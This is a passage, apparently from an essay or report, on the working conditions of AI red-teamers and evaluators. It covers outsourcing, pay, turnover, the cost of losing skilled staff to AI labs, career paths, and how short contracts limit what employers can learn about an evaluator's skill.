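Outsourced red-teamers have fewer labour protections, less job security and few career opportunities, according to Gillespie and colleagues. Salaried staff are more secure but may be unable to refuse an assignment. Non-disclosure agreements can stop people from complaining publicly about their working conditions. AI companies also offer some outside experts prestige, free use of their models or the prospect of a job instead of paying them.

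Little reliable information about pay is public. Kim and colleagues paid participants $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, or about $15 to $19 an hour. That was compensation for taking part in a study, so it is weak evidence of professional rates.

Nobody seems to have published how many evaluators leave their jobs each year either. More than half of Ren and colleagues' interviewees had under a year's experience of red-teaming, and none had more than four. That could mean people leave quickly, or that the field is new.

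An employer can lose as much from evaluators leaving as from outdated tests. If 30 per cent of evaluators leave each year, about half of those hired today will be gone in two years. Over the same period, a test that predicts both lasting and changing performance loses about 44 per cent of its validity.

The loss is greater if the best people leave, and evaluation groups are especially at risk of this because AI labs want the same skills. Suppose labs recruit the best two members of a team of ten chosen by structured interview, and the group replaces them with people as good as the team's average. The team's average performance falls by about 0.23 standard deviations, roughly a third of the 0.74 it gained by using structured interviews. By Schmidt and Hunter's rule, that costs about $190,000 a year if each member's salary is $200,000. The group could pay each of the two an extra $90,000 a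 year and still come out slightly ahead, if it knew who they were and had the money. People who move to a lab may still do safety work there, so their departure isn't necessarily a loss to safety.

Higher pay won't keep people who see no future in the work. Zhang and colleagues call for proper career paths for red-teamers. A lab could, for example, promote its best judges without making them managers, so they keep judging models.

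Short contracts also limit what an employer can learn about its staff. At two planted flaws a week, a contractor would see only 26 in three months, so the employer could measure their hit rate only to within about 17 percentage points. It would have to decide whether to renew the contract before it could tell a good evaluator from an average one.
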